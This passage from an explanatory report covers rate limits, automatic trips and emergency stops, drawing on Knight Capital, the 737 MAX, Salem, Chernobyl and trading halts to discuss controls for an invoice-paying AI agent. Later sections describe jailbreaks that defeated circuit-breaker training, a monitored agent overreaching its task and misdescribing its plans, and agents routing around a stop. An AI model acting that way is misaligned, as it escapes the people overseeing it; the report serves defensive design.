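When each agent has its own limit, the total the company can pay out still grows with the number of agents. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that if N senders each stay within a rate r and a burst b, together they may send at a rate of Nr with a burst of Nb. Suppose the company runs 20 copies of its invoice agent, each with its own bucket that holds 10 payments and refills at one a minute. In 30 minutes they could make 800 payments, worth $1.6 million at the average amount, which is more than the $600,000 that one agent could pay with no limit.

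In ordinary network traffic, senders rarely all burst at once, but copies of one agent could easily do so if they read the same corrupted supplier register. The company can prevent this by making every payment pass through one shared bucket at the bank connection.

A fraudster can also split a large payment into smaller ones. Eight invoices for $5,000 each get past a cap that would stop one for $40,000, and spreading them across eight supplier accounts gets past a limit on payments to each supplier. Only a limit on total payments across all suppliers covers both cases.

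*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI safety methods are designed for a single system, although a group of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. In the paper's example, one agent coordinates a financial report while others search for company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. The paper focuses mainly on the risk of a future network whose combined abilities match those of people in every area. The problem with separate limits for each agent is much more ordinary, since it can arise with just several copies of the same agent.

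The number of agents can also grow by itself if agents can start other agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the limits in Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on software projects in response to events such as a new issue report. If each agent could start three more, the fifth generation would have 243 agents. By default, a workflow can therefore assign only one agent and start only one other workflow. Projects can raise these limits, but users cannot turn off the fixed delays of 10 seconds between agent launches and 5 seconds between workflow launches.

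If each workflow starts one more, the chain can still become long. GitHub stops an agent after 20 minutes by default, runs one agent job at a time for each AI engine, and lets a project set a time after which a workflow will no longer run. A project can also restrict how often each user triggers a workflow, for example to five runs an hour. By default, this limit exempts administrators, maintainers and anyone else with permission to change the project, so an attacker who took over one of those accounts would also be exempt.

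### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because its software had no working limit on the total amount it could trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

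Knight's order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the market. An old function in the router originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005, and never retested the function without it. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the old function's activation flag. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work.

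When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending child orders without counting them. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

Staff had several chances to catch the fault. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers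 too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so Knight would have passed the limit almost at once. Its eventual loss was about 7% of the positions' value, which on a $2 million position would be $140,000. The loss under an enforced limit would probably have been somewhat higher, because orders already in the market could still have been filled. To reduce that extra loss, a limit has to count each order when it is sent, before it is filled.

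US law already required such a limit. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its main provisions during 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject three kinds of orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset total for credit or capital;
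- orders that exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The rule therefore covers limits per action, per period and in total. A market-wide trading halt can't replace these limits, because it takes effect only when prices have fallen far enough across the market, and one firm can ruin itself long before then.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. A legal requirement for an automatic limit is only procedural oversight until someone builds and tests the limit.

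### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had a limit on how far each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, but no effective limit on the total movement. Boeing added this software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

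Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to the *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's investigation, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

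MCAS could then activate repeatedly. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, explains that pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that even a brief press reset MCAS, and that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. When pilots corrected only part of each movement, the remainder added up until they could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

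On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. Over about the last six minutes, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA responded in November with an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew appears to have switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, and later switched it back on. MCAS then activated again, and 157 people died.

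Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would respond in time. The assumed response time was four seconds according to the House committee, but three according to *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), which cites the Indonesian investigators' final report. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

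Accounts conflict on whether Boeing's simulator tests let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or up to 0.81 degrees. At that speed, the full 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, which matches the movements the flight recorders captured. AirInsight lists a similar finding from the report, that the tests never let the stabiliser reach 2.5 degrees. Boeing, however, told the NTSB that its tests had covered the maximum. Either way, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not considered repeated activations. The NTSB found that the tests also left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off, and these alarms made the fault harder for the crews to recognise.

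Boeing's engineers had discussed the danger. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his corrections, and an engineer asked what would happen if a sensor failed. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either accident flight. A second engineer who raised concerns was told that this did not seem to be a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. A review meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing had already built a safer version for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

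After the crashes, Boeing changed the 737 MAX software to compare both sensors and to let MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It also limited the stabiliser's position so that MCAS has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new limit is based on how much stabiliser movement the pilots can counteract. That is a better basis for a safety limit than what MCAS needs to do its job, which Boeing used for the original limit of 2.5 degrees.

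### Control rods in nuclear reactors

US design rules for nuclear plants require designers to limit how much, and how fast, a reactor's control systems can increase reactivity, the measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. For example, control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them from the core speeds up the chain reaction.

In many pressurised-water reactors built by Westinghouse, the drive mechanism moves the control rods in steps of five-eighths of an inch, at no more than 72 steps a minute. A faulty controller that withdrew the rods continuously would move them less than four inches in five seconds and take about three minutes to pull them all the way out. The speed limit gives the automatic shutdown time to work, since the shutdown drops the rods back into the core within a few seconds.

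If the housing of a control rod drive breaks, the drive can no longer limit the rod's speed, and the pressure inside the reactor can throw the rod out in about a tenth of a second. To limit how much reactivity this adds, operating rules keep the rods mostly withdrawn when the reactor runs at high power, so an ejected rod has little left to add.

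## Automatic trips and circuit breakers

The speed limit on a reactor's control rods leaves time for a trip, the reactor's automatic shutdown, to take effect. A trip does not slow normal work as a rate limit does, but when it fires, it stops the whole process, including actions that every other check would have allowed.

### The parts of a trip

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, divide a trip into sensors, logic and final elements. A trip usually needs a latch and a rule for reset as well. Take the freeze that stops the invoice agent once payments to new suppliers pass $50,000 in an hour:

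1. The sensor is a counter at the bank connection that adds up the past hour's payments to new suppliers.
2. The logic compares the total with the threshold. If there are several sensors, it also counts how many of them report a breach.
3. The final element does the stopping. In a chemical plant it might be a valve, and in a reactor it is a breaker that cuts power to the control rod drives. Here, a program revokes the agent's bank credential.
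4. The latch keeps the trip in force after the measurement returns to normal. Without it, payments could resume as soon as the earliest ones dropped out of the hourly total.
5. The reset rule sets out who may restart the system and what they must check first.

A trip should not share parts with the system it guards. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank in which one level sensor, controller and valve manage normal filling, and a second sensor, controller and valve prevent an overflow. For the same reason, the invoice counter should be at the bank connection. If the agent reported its own total, a fault in the agent could also keep the trip from activating.

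Engineers often design the final element so that it needs power to keep the process running, which is called de-energise-to-trip. A reactor's drive mechanisms need electricity to hold the control rods up, so cutting the power drops the rods into the core. A broken wire or a dead power supply therefore also shuts the reactor down. In software, an agent's bank credential could expire every 60 seconds unless a monitoring program renews it. Payments would then stop within a minute if the monitor crashed. If the monitor had to revoke the credential by command, a crash would leave the agent free to keep paying.

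This design causes more spurious trips, because every crash of the monitor now halts payments. It also works only where "off" is a safe state.

### How often a trip fails

An automatic trip is idle almost all the time, so a broken one can look exactly like a working one. Engineers use the term "dangerous undetected failure" for a hidden fault that would prevent a trip and that only a test or a real emergency reveals.

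Suppose these failures occur at a rate of λ a year, and staff test the trip every T years and repair whatever they find. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. On average it happens halfway through the interval, so the trip is out of action for the remaining half. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

PFD ≈ λT/2

If λ is 0.02 per year, or one failure in 50 years, testing the equipment every year gives a probability of 0.01, and testing it every five years gives 0.05.

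The parts of a trip work in series, so their failure probabilities roughly add up. If the sensor's failure probability is 0.01, the logic's 0.001 and the valve's 0.02, the whole trip's is about 0.031. With a perfect sensor, it would still be about 0.021.

Designers can install several sensors or complete channels and let them vote. With three channels, any two of which can trip the system, the trip fails only if at least two channels have failed. The formula becomes:

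PFD ≈ (λT)²

With λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, this is 0.0004, 25 times better than a single channel. But the formula assumes that the channels fail independently. If a share β of failures disables all three at once, because of a bad batch of parts or the same maintenance error, they add βλT/2. A share of 5% adds 0.0005, which is more than the independent failures contribute. The total is about 0.0009, only about 11 times better than a single channel. A fourth channel would not reduce the 0.0005. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, which uses a share of 10%, common causes account for 87% of the total.

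These formulas ignore the time that repairs take. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a two-channel system in which each repair takes a month. If staff disconnect both channels while they fix one, repairs contribute 0.00146 to the probability of failure, while hidden failures contribute less than 0.00003. Stopping the process during the repair removes the contribution from repairs.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas from the international standard for safety electronics. These include repair times and the failures that a system's own diagnostics detect. *The Key Variables Needed for PFDavg Calculation*, from the safety consultancy exida, warns that even the standard's equations omit several important variables and can make a design look safer than it is.

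### Missed trips and spurious trips

A voting rule that makes missed trips rarer can make spurious trips more common. The table below uses the same hidden failure rate, yearly tests and 5% common-cause share. It also assumes that each channel raises a false alarm once in 10 years, that staff fix the channel within a day, and that 5% of false alarms affect every channel at once.

| Channels needed to trip | Chance of missing a real emergency | Spurious trips |
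|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.0006 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.02 | One in about 200 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0009 | One in about 200 years |

With two channels, the designer has to choose between reducing missed trips and reducing false ones. A third channel with two-out-of-three voting reduces both, which is why this arrangement is so common where a shutdown is expensive. It also lets staff take one channel out for testing while the other two remain in service.

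Spurious trips affect safety as well as cost. Restarting a plant carries its own risks, and operators who have seen a trip fire many times for no reason may want to raise its threshold or switch it off.

### Reactor protection systems

In real reactors, common causes can matter even more than the 5% example suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the protection systems of Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. It screened about 15,000 events, estimated how often each component failed, and combined the estimates in a model of the whole system. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates that in one common design, the automatic system would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 5.7. Common causes account for about 95% of that failure probability.

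Almost half of the total came from one pair of electronic cards. The system has two parallel sets of logic, called trains, and each train sends its trip signal through a single card. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant. The reactor was already shut down, and staff found the fault before they restarted it.

An operator who trips the reactor by hand reduces the chance of failure by about 75%, to 5.5 in a million. The wiring matters more than the operator's judgement, because the manual signal bypasses the two cards. A manual button wired through the same cards would reduce the chance of failure far less.

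Most earlier risk assessments predicted that the main weakness would be the breakers that cut power to the control rods. In the NRC's study, breakers accounted for less than 10% of the automatic system's failures. They had been a much bigger problem in the early 1980s.

### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up at 20% power when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal to two breakers. Opening either one would have dropped the control rods, but both stayed closed. Operators, who had seen the water level falling, tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

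Staff investigated the reasons for the manual trip but did not notice that the automatic one had failed, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that control room indications and computer data showed the failure. The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. This time operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* notes that no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

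Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment followed the de-energise-to-trip principle, so when its coil lost power, a latch released and the breaker opened. The shunt trip opened the breaker when its coil received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual control operated both. At Salem, the coils lost power as they should have, but the latches jammed. De-energise-to-trip protects against lost power and broken wires, but not against stuck moving parts.

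The plant was designed so that either of two breakers could trip the reactor, but both had the same type of latch and received the same poor maintenance. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes excessive wear to that maintenance. The NRC had sent plants notices about related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981, and one breaker at Salem's second reactor had failed to open on 6 January 1983. The NRC found that the work orders for that month's maintenance classified the job as unrelated to safety equipment and exempt from quality assurance review.

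NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 0.0023 for each of the two events. They assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in 10. The estimate may be too high because their model did not account for the reactor's low power level. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

The NRC then required Westinghouse plants to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, so that a jammed undervoltage latch could no longer block the trip. Plants had to test the two devices separately and test safety equipment after maintenance. They also had to work out why a reactor had tripped before restarting it, which would have exposed the failure of 22 February. According to Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, Salem's owner proposed testing each undervoltage coil every 31 days. By the λT/2 formula, monthly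 tests leave about a twelfth of the risk that yearly tests would.

The weakness was uncommon but not unique to Salem. The NRC ordered checks at 50 facilities, and its *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* records malfunctions of the attachment at only two other sites.

### A trip that waits until the last moment

Spurious trips are a particular problem in a fighter jet, where the trip takes the controls away from the pilot. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) deals with this by acting extremely late. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB News, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The pilot gets the controls back once the aircraft is on a safe path.

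Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains that the designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which includes not exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying or combat manoeuvres. Third, it must prevent collisions. One argument for this order is that pilots would have had good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. According to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US public servants, pilots initially resisted Auto GCAS because they feared nuisance alerts and did not want to give up control. Many changed their minds after the system saved its first life, within weeks of installation.

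In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests are representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560, the usual 95% upper limit after that many successes. This is a good result, but it also shows that demonstrating even modest reliability takes many trials.

Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by 2 December 2026, according to the manufacturer's count in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, and experts can disagree. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves on another jet, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. There is little doubt about some saves, such as one Shapiro describes in which a student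 lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and the system recovered it less than four seconds before impact.

Auto GCAS can wait this long because its designers know how an F-16 climbs and where the ground is. When the point of no return is harder to predict, the threshold needs a wider margin, which makes spurious trips more likely. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot can also override the F-16 system.

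### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have had to find their thresholds largely by trial and error. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. They have since changed the thresholds several times, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes.

| Period | Fall that set off the first halt | What happened |
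|---|---|---|
| From 1988 | 250 Dow points, then equal to 12% | No halts |
| From early 1997 | 350 Dow points, initially about 5.4% | Two halts on 27 October 1997, the first after a fall of only 4.5% |
| From 1998 | 10% of the Dow | No halt in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in minutes and rebounded |
| From 2013 | 7% of the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020 |

The early thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they became stricter as share prices rose, though no one had decided to tighten them. A fixed spending limit in dollars has the same problem when a company grows.

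Today, a computer compares the S&P 500 every second with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day. After a halt, trading resumes through an auction in each stock, which gathers buy and sell orders and sets a price before continuous trading begins again.

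In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after one second. The circuit breaker worked in all of the more than 9,000 stocks it covered. Futures on the same indices trade on a separate exchange, CME, whose staff halted them by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

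The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices became less erratic after trading resumed. But a fall in volatility after a panic does not prove that the halt caused it, and the group's members came from the exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body (FINRA) and large financial firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in affected and less affected groups. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

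### The magnet effect

A trading halt may also bring about the fall in prices it is meant to interrupt. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience is the best-known example. On 4 January 2016, the country introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell had to do so before the market fell another two percentage points. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. Many concluded that China's two thresholds had been too low and too close together. US regulators had a similar problem in 1997, when the second halt came 24 minutes after trading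 resumed from the first.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model that Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors built of how circuit breakers affect trading before a halt. In the model, a halt traps investors in their positions while news keeps arriving, so they want to hold fewer shares as the market nears the threshold. The researchers also examined S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading increased near a threshold, and that the balance of price moves shifted towards larger falls. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also found that prices appeared to accelerate towards the threshold in March 2020.

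But the market would probably behave this way during a panic even without a breaker, because large falls both bring it close to the threshold and make it volatile. The futures data fit the model, but it is hard to use them to distinguish between the two explanations.

Other evidence counts against the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied trades and price quotes around the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. The working group also rejected the effect, arguing that the index fell further after each halt and stopped before 13%, so neither threshold seemed to attract it. This argument is weaker evidence, because the magnet effect concerns the rush before a halt, not where prices settle afterwards.

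On balance, there is little sign of a strong magnet effect at 7% in the United States. The effect is more plausible in China, where the breaker's thresholds were tight for a market with large everyday swings. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to normal volatility and looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, all four halts were spurious trips, though each stopped trading for only 15 minutes plus the time needed to reopen.

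### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers use the same name for a trip between two programs. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. It deals with a service that has become slow or stopped working, while other programs keep calling it and make the overload worse. The breaker sits between them and has three states:

- **Closed:** calls pass through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts how many fail.
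- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call at once, which gives the service time to recover.
- **Half-open:** after a set wait, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

Suppose the invoice agent's supplier register stops responding. A breaker might open after five of the last ten look-ups fail, wait 60 seconds and then allow one test look-up. When the register recovers, the agent resumes work without anyone having to intervene.

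This automatic reset would be dangerous for a trip that guards against fraud. If the breaker had frozen payments because many were going to a suspicious new supplier, it would allow one trial payment after a minute. The bank would process that payment without an error even if it was fraudulent, so the breaker would close and the fraud would continue. A trip that guards against harm should stay latched until someone has found the cause.

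### What a trip for an AI agent can measure

An automatic trip needs a quantity that changes when something goes wrong, and no single measurement is enough for an AI agent. Error rates reveal a broken tool or an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent that is paying a fraudster may produce no errors. Spending is easy to measure and hard to disguise, but it reveals small thefts late or not at all.

Denied requests are a useful third signal, and the enforcement point already records them. An agent that repeatedly requests forbidden actions deserves attention because it is either under attack, pursuing the wrong goal or working under a badly written policy. Claude Code has a trip of this kind, which returns it to manual approval after repeated blocks.

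*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes comparing what an agent does with the task it was given. In its example, a hospital agent that should be summarising one patient's record starts querying the whole database, so a monitor halts it and flags the case for review. The monitor also logs the agent's stated goals and plans, but the queries are better evidence because a misled agent can describe its plans inaccurately.

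A classifier can score actions for signs of harm, but its threshold needs the same care as a voting rule. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of false invoices and 1% of genuine ones, and the company pays 200 genuine invoices a day. Freezing the agent after a single flag would cause about two spurious trips a day. If errors are independent, requiring three flags among the last 20 payments would reduce that to about one every 33 working days, and a run of false invoices would still have a 94% chance of tripping the freeze within five payments. With a cap of $5,000 on each payment, a trip within five payments limits the loss to $25,000.

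Real errors are rarely independent. A batch of genuine but unusual invoices from a new contractor could easily produce three flags in a row. A patient fraudster could submit one false invoice a day, each with only about a 4% chance of tripping the freeze. Catching this fraud requires a cumulative limit or a review of individual payments.

### A training method with the same name

In AI research, "circuit breakers" can also mean a method of training a model, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The method changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It has no external sensor, latch or reset.

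The researchers start with two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary. They run both through the original model and the model in training, then compare the two sets of internal representations. For harmful text, training pushes the new representations, h′, away from the direction of the original ones, h, by reducing:

max(0, cos(h, h′))

This quantity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For ordinary text, training keeps the distance between h and h′ small, so the model still works normally. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its internal state moves away from the one that would let it continue, and the answer usually becomes nonsense.

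Circuit-breaker training differs from training a model to refuse, which teaches it to recognise harmful requests. An attacker can disguise a request, but the harmful answer still has to pass through the model's internal representations. In the original tests, attacks on a small Llama 3 model succeeded 38% of the time before circuit-breaker training and 4% after. For a Mistral model, the rate fell from 77% to 10%. Both models kept nearly all their ordinary abilities.

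Later tests used stronger attacks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate by directly adjusting the numbers that represent the input text, which requires access to the model's internals, as with a model anyone can download. Li, Han and colleagues needed no such access in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Their human testers spread each attack over several messages and succeeded up to 70% of the time against a group of defences that included circuit breakers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

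The training still makes casual misuse harder, but it cannot guarantee that a determined attacker will fail. If the trip detected the attack, the invoice agent's credential would stop working no matter how the attacker had persuaded the model.

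## Stopping a system that is already running

An automatic trip responds only to what its sensors measure, so people also need a way to stop a running system themselves. The stop has to reach every part of the system that can still do harm and leave the system in a safe state. Cutting the power does not always achieve this, even for ordinary machines.

### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 uses the power to stop the machine and then cuts it. Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on, so it does not count as an emergency stop.

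The choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop depends on whether the machine needs power to stop quickly. A heavy grinding wheel with an electric brake might stop in three seconds under power but spin for a minute without it, so it needs a category 1 stop. A conveyor belt that stops as soon as its motor does can use category 0, which has fewer parts that can fail.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares how engineers and lawmakers have handled stopping escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents. The comparison covers four questions: what the technology can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because its red button halts the steps, anyone may press it, and nobody needs training to see that a rider is in trouble.

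Even this stop can fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

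Publicizing an escalator's stop button also carries a risk, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### Stops that need a sequence

In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose a vessel holds chemicals that give off heat as they react, and a pump circulates cooling water around it. Cutting the plant's power would stop the pump but not the reaction. The mixture would get hotter, which would speed up the reaction and release more heat, until the vessel burst or vented toxic gas. Operators therefore stop the flow of fresh chemicals first and keep the pump running until the mixture is safe.

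US safety rules require plants to assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. When a federal court closes a dangerous workplace, it cannot bar the workers needed to bring the operation to a safe and orderly stop.

On a railway, a train that stops between stations becomes an obstacle for the next one. Perez recounts an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway that required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. The next train set them off, and its driver had to stop. Today, a crew can clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system treat that section as occupied and turn the signals behind it to danger.

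When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver instead of stopping the train, so the driver can carry on to a platform where people can get off safely. This is sensible, but passengers may not know that anyone has received the alert. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

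A stopped system can also become dangerous again if it depends on something that is later shut off. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

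### Chernobyl

At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown probably helped destroy the reactor. On 26 April 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. An international advisory group mainly blamed the operators in its first report later that year, but put much more weight on the reactor's design in its 1992 revision, INSAG-7.

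The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling system and blocked a trip that would have shut down the reactor when its turbines stopped. They had also withdrawn most of the control rods to keep the power up. Later calculations put the remaining margin at the equivalent of about eight inserted rods, although the rules required at least 15.

The control rods had a dangerous flaw when they started fully withdrawn. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing section. In the withdrawn position, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with more than a metre of water below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than the absorbing section, and fewer than water. When an operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40 a.m., the rods began to move down together, and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived.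 The shutdown therefore increased reactivity there at first. Power surged within seconds, but the rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully.

INSAG-7 judged that inserting the rods was probably the decisive factor in the surge, though it did not claim to be certain what started it. Steam bubbles in the cooling water probably contributed, because boiling increased reactivity in this type of reactor. Switching off the emergency cooling did not cause the accident. The blocked trip would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier, so leaving it connected might not have saved the reactor.

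Engineers had noticed the rods' flaw during tests at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it. The shutdown worked from a normal operating position, with many rods partly inserted. Engineers need to test a stop under the unusual conditions in which people are most likely to need it.

### Where a stop can act on an AI agent

An AI agent has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies are experimenting with several layers of controls for stopping them. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent and finds that stopping it at any one of them leaves something running. The table below adapts that list to the invoice agent and adds its credentials and network connection.

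| Where the stop acts | Immediate effect | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The agent gets no new decisions from the model | The agent's program carries out requests it already has | The model's provider |
| Tool access | The agent cannot call the payment tool | The agent may try another route, such as emailing the bank | The company |
| Credentials | The bank rejects new payments from the agent | The bank processes payments it has already accepted | The company and the bank |
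| The agent's server | The agent's program stops | A schedule may start another copy elsewhere | The company or its cloud provider |
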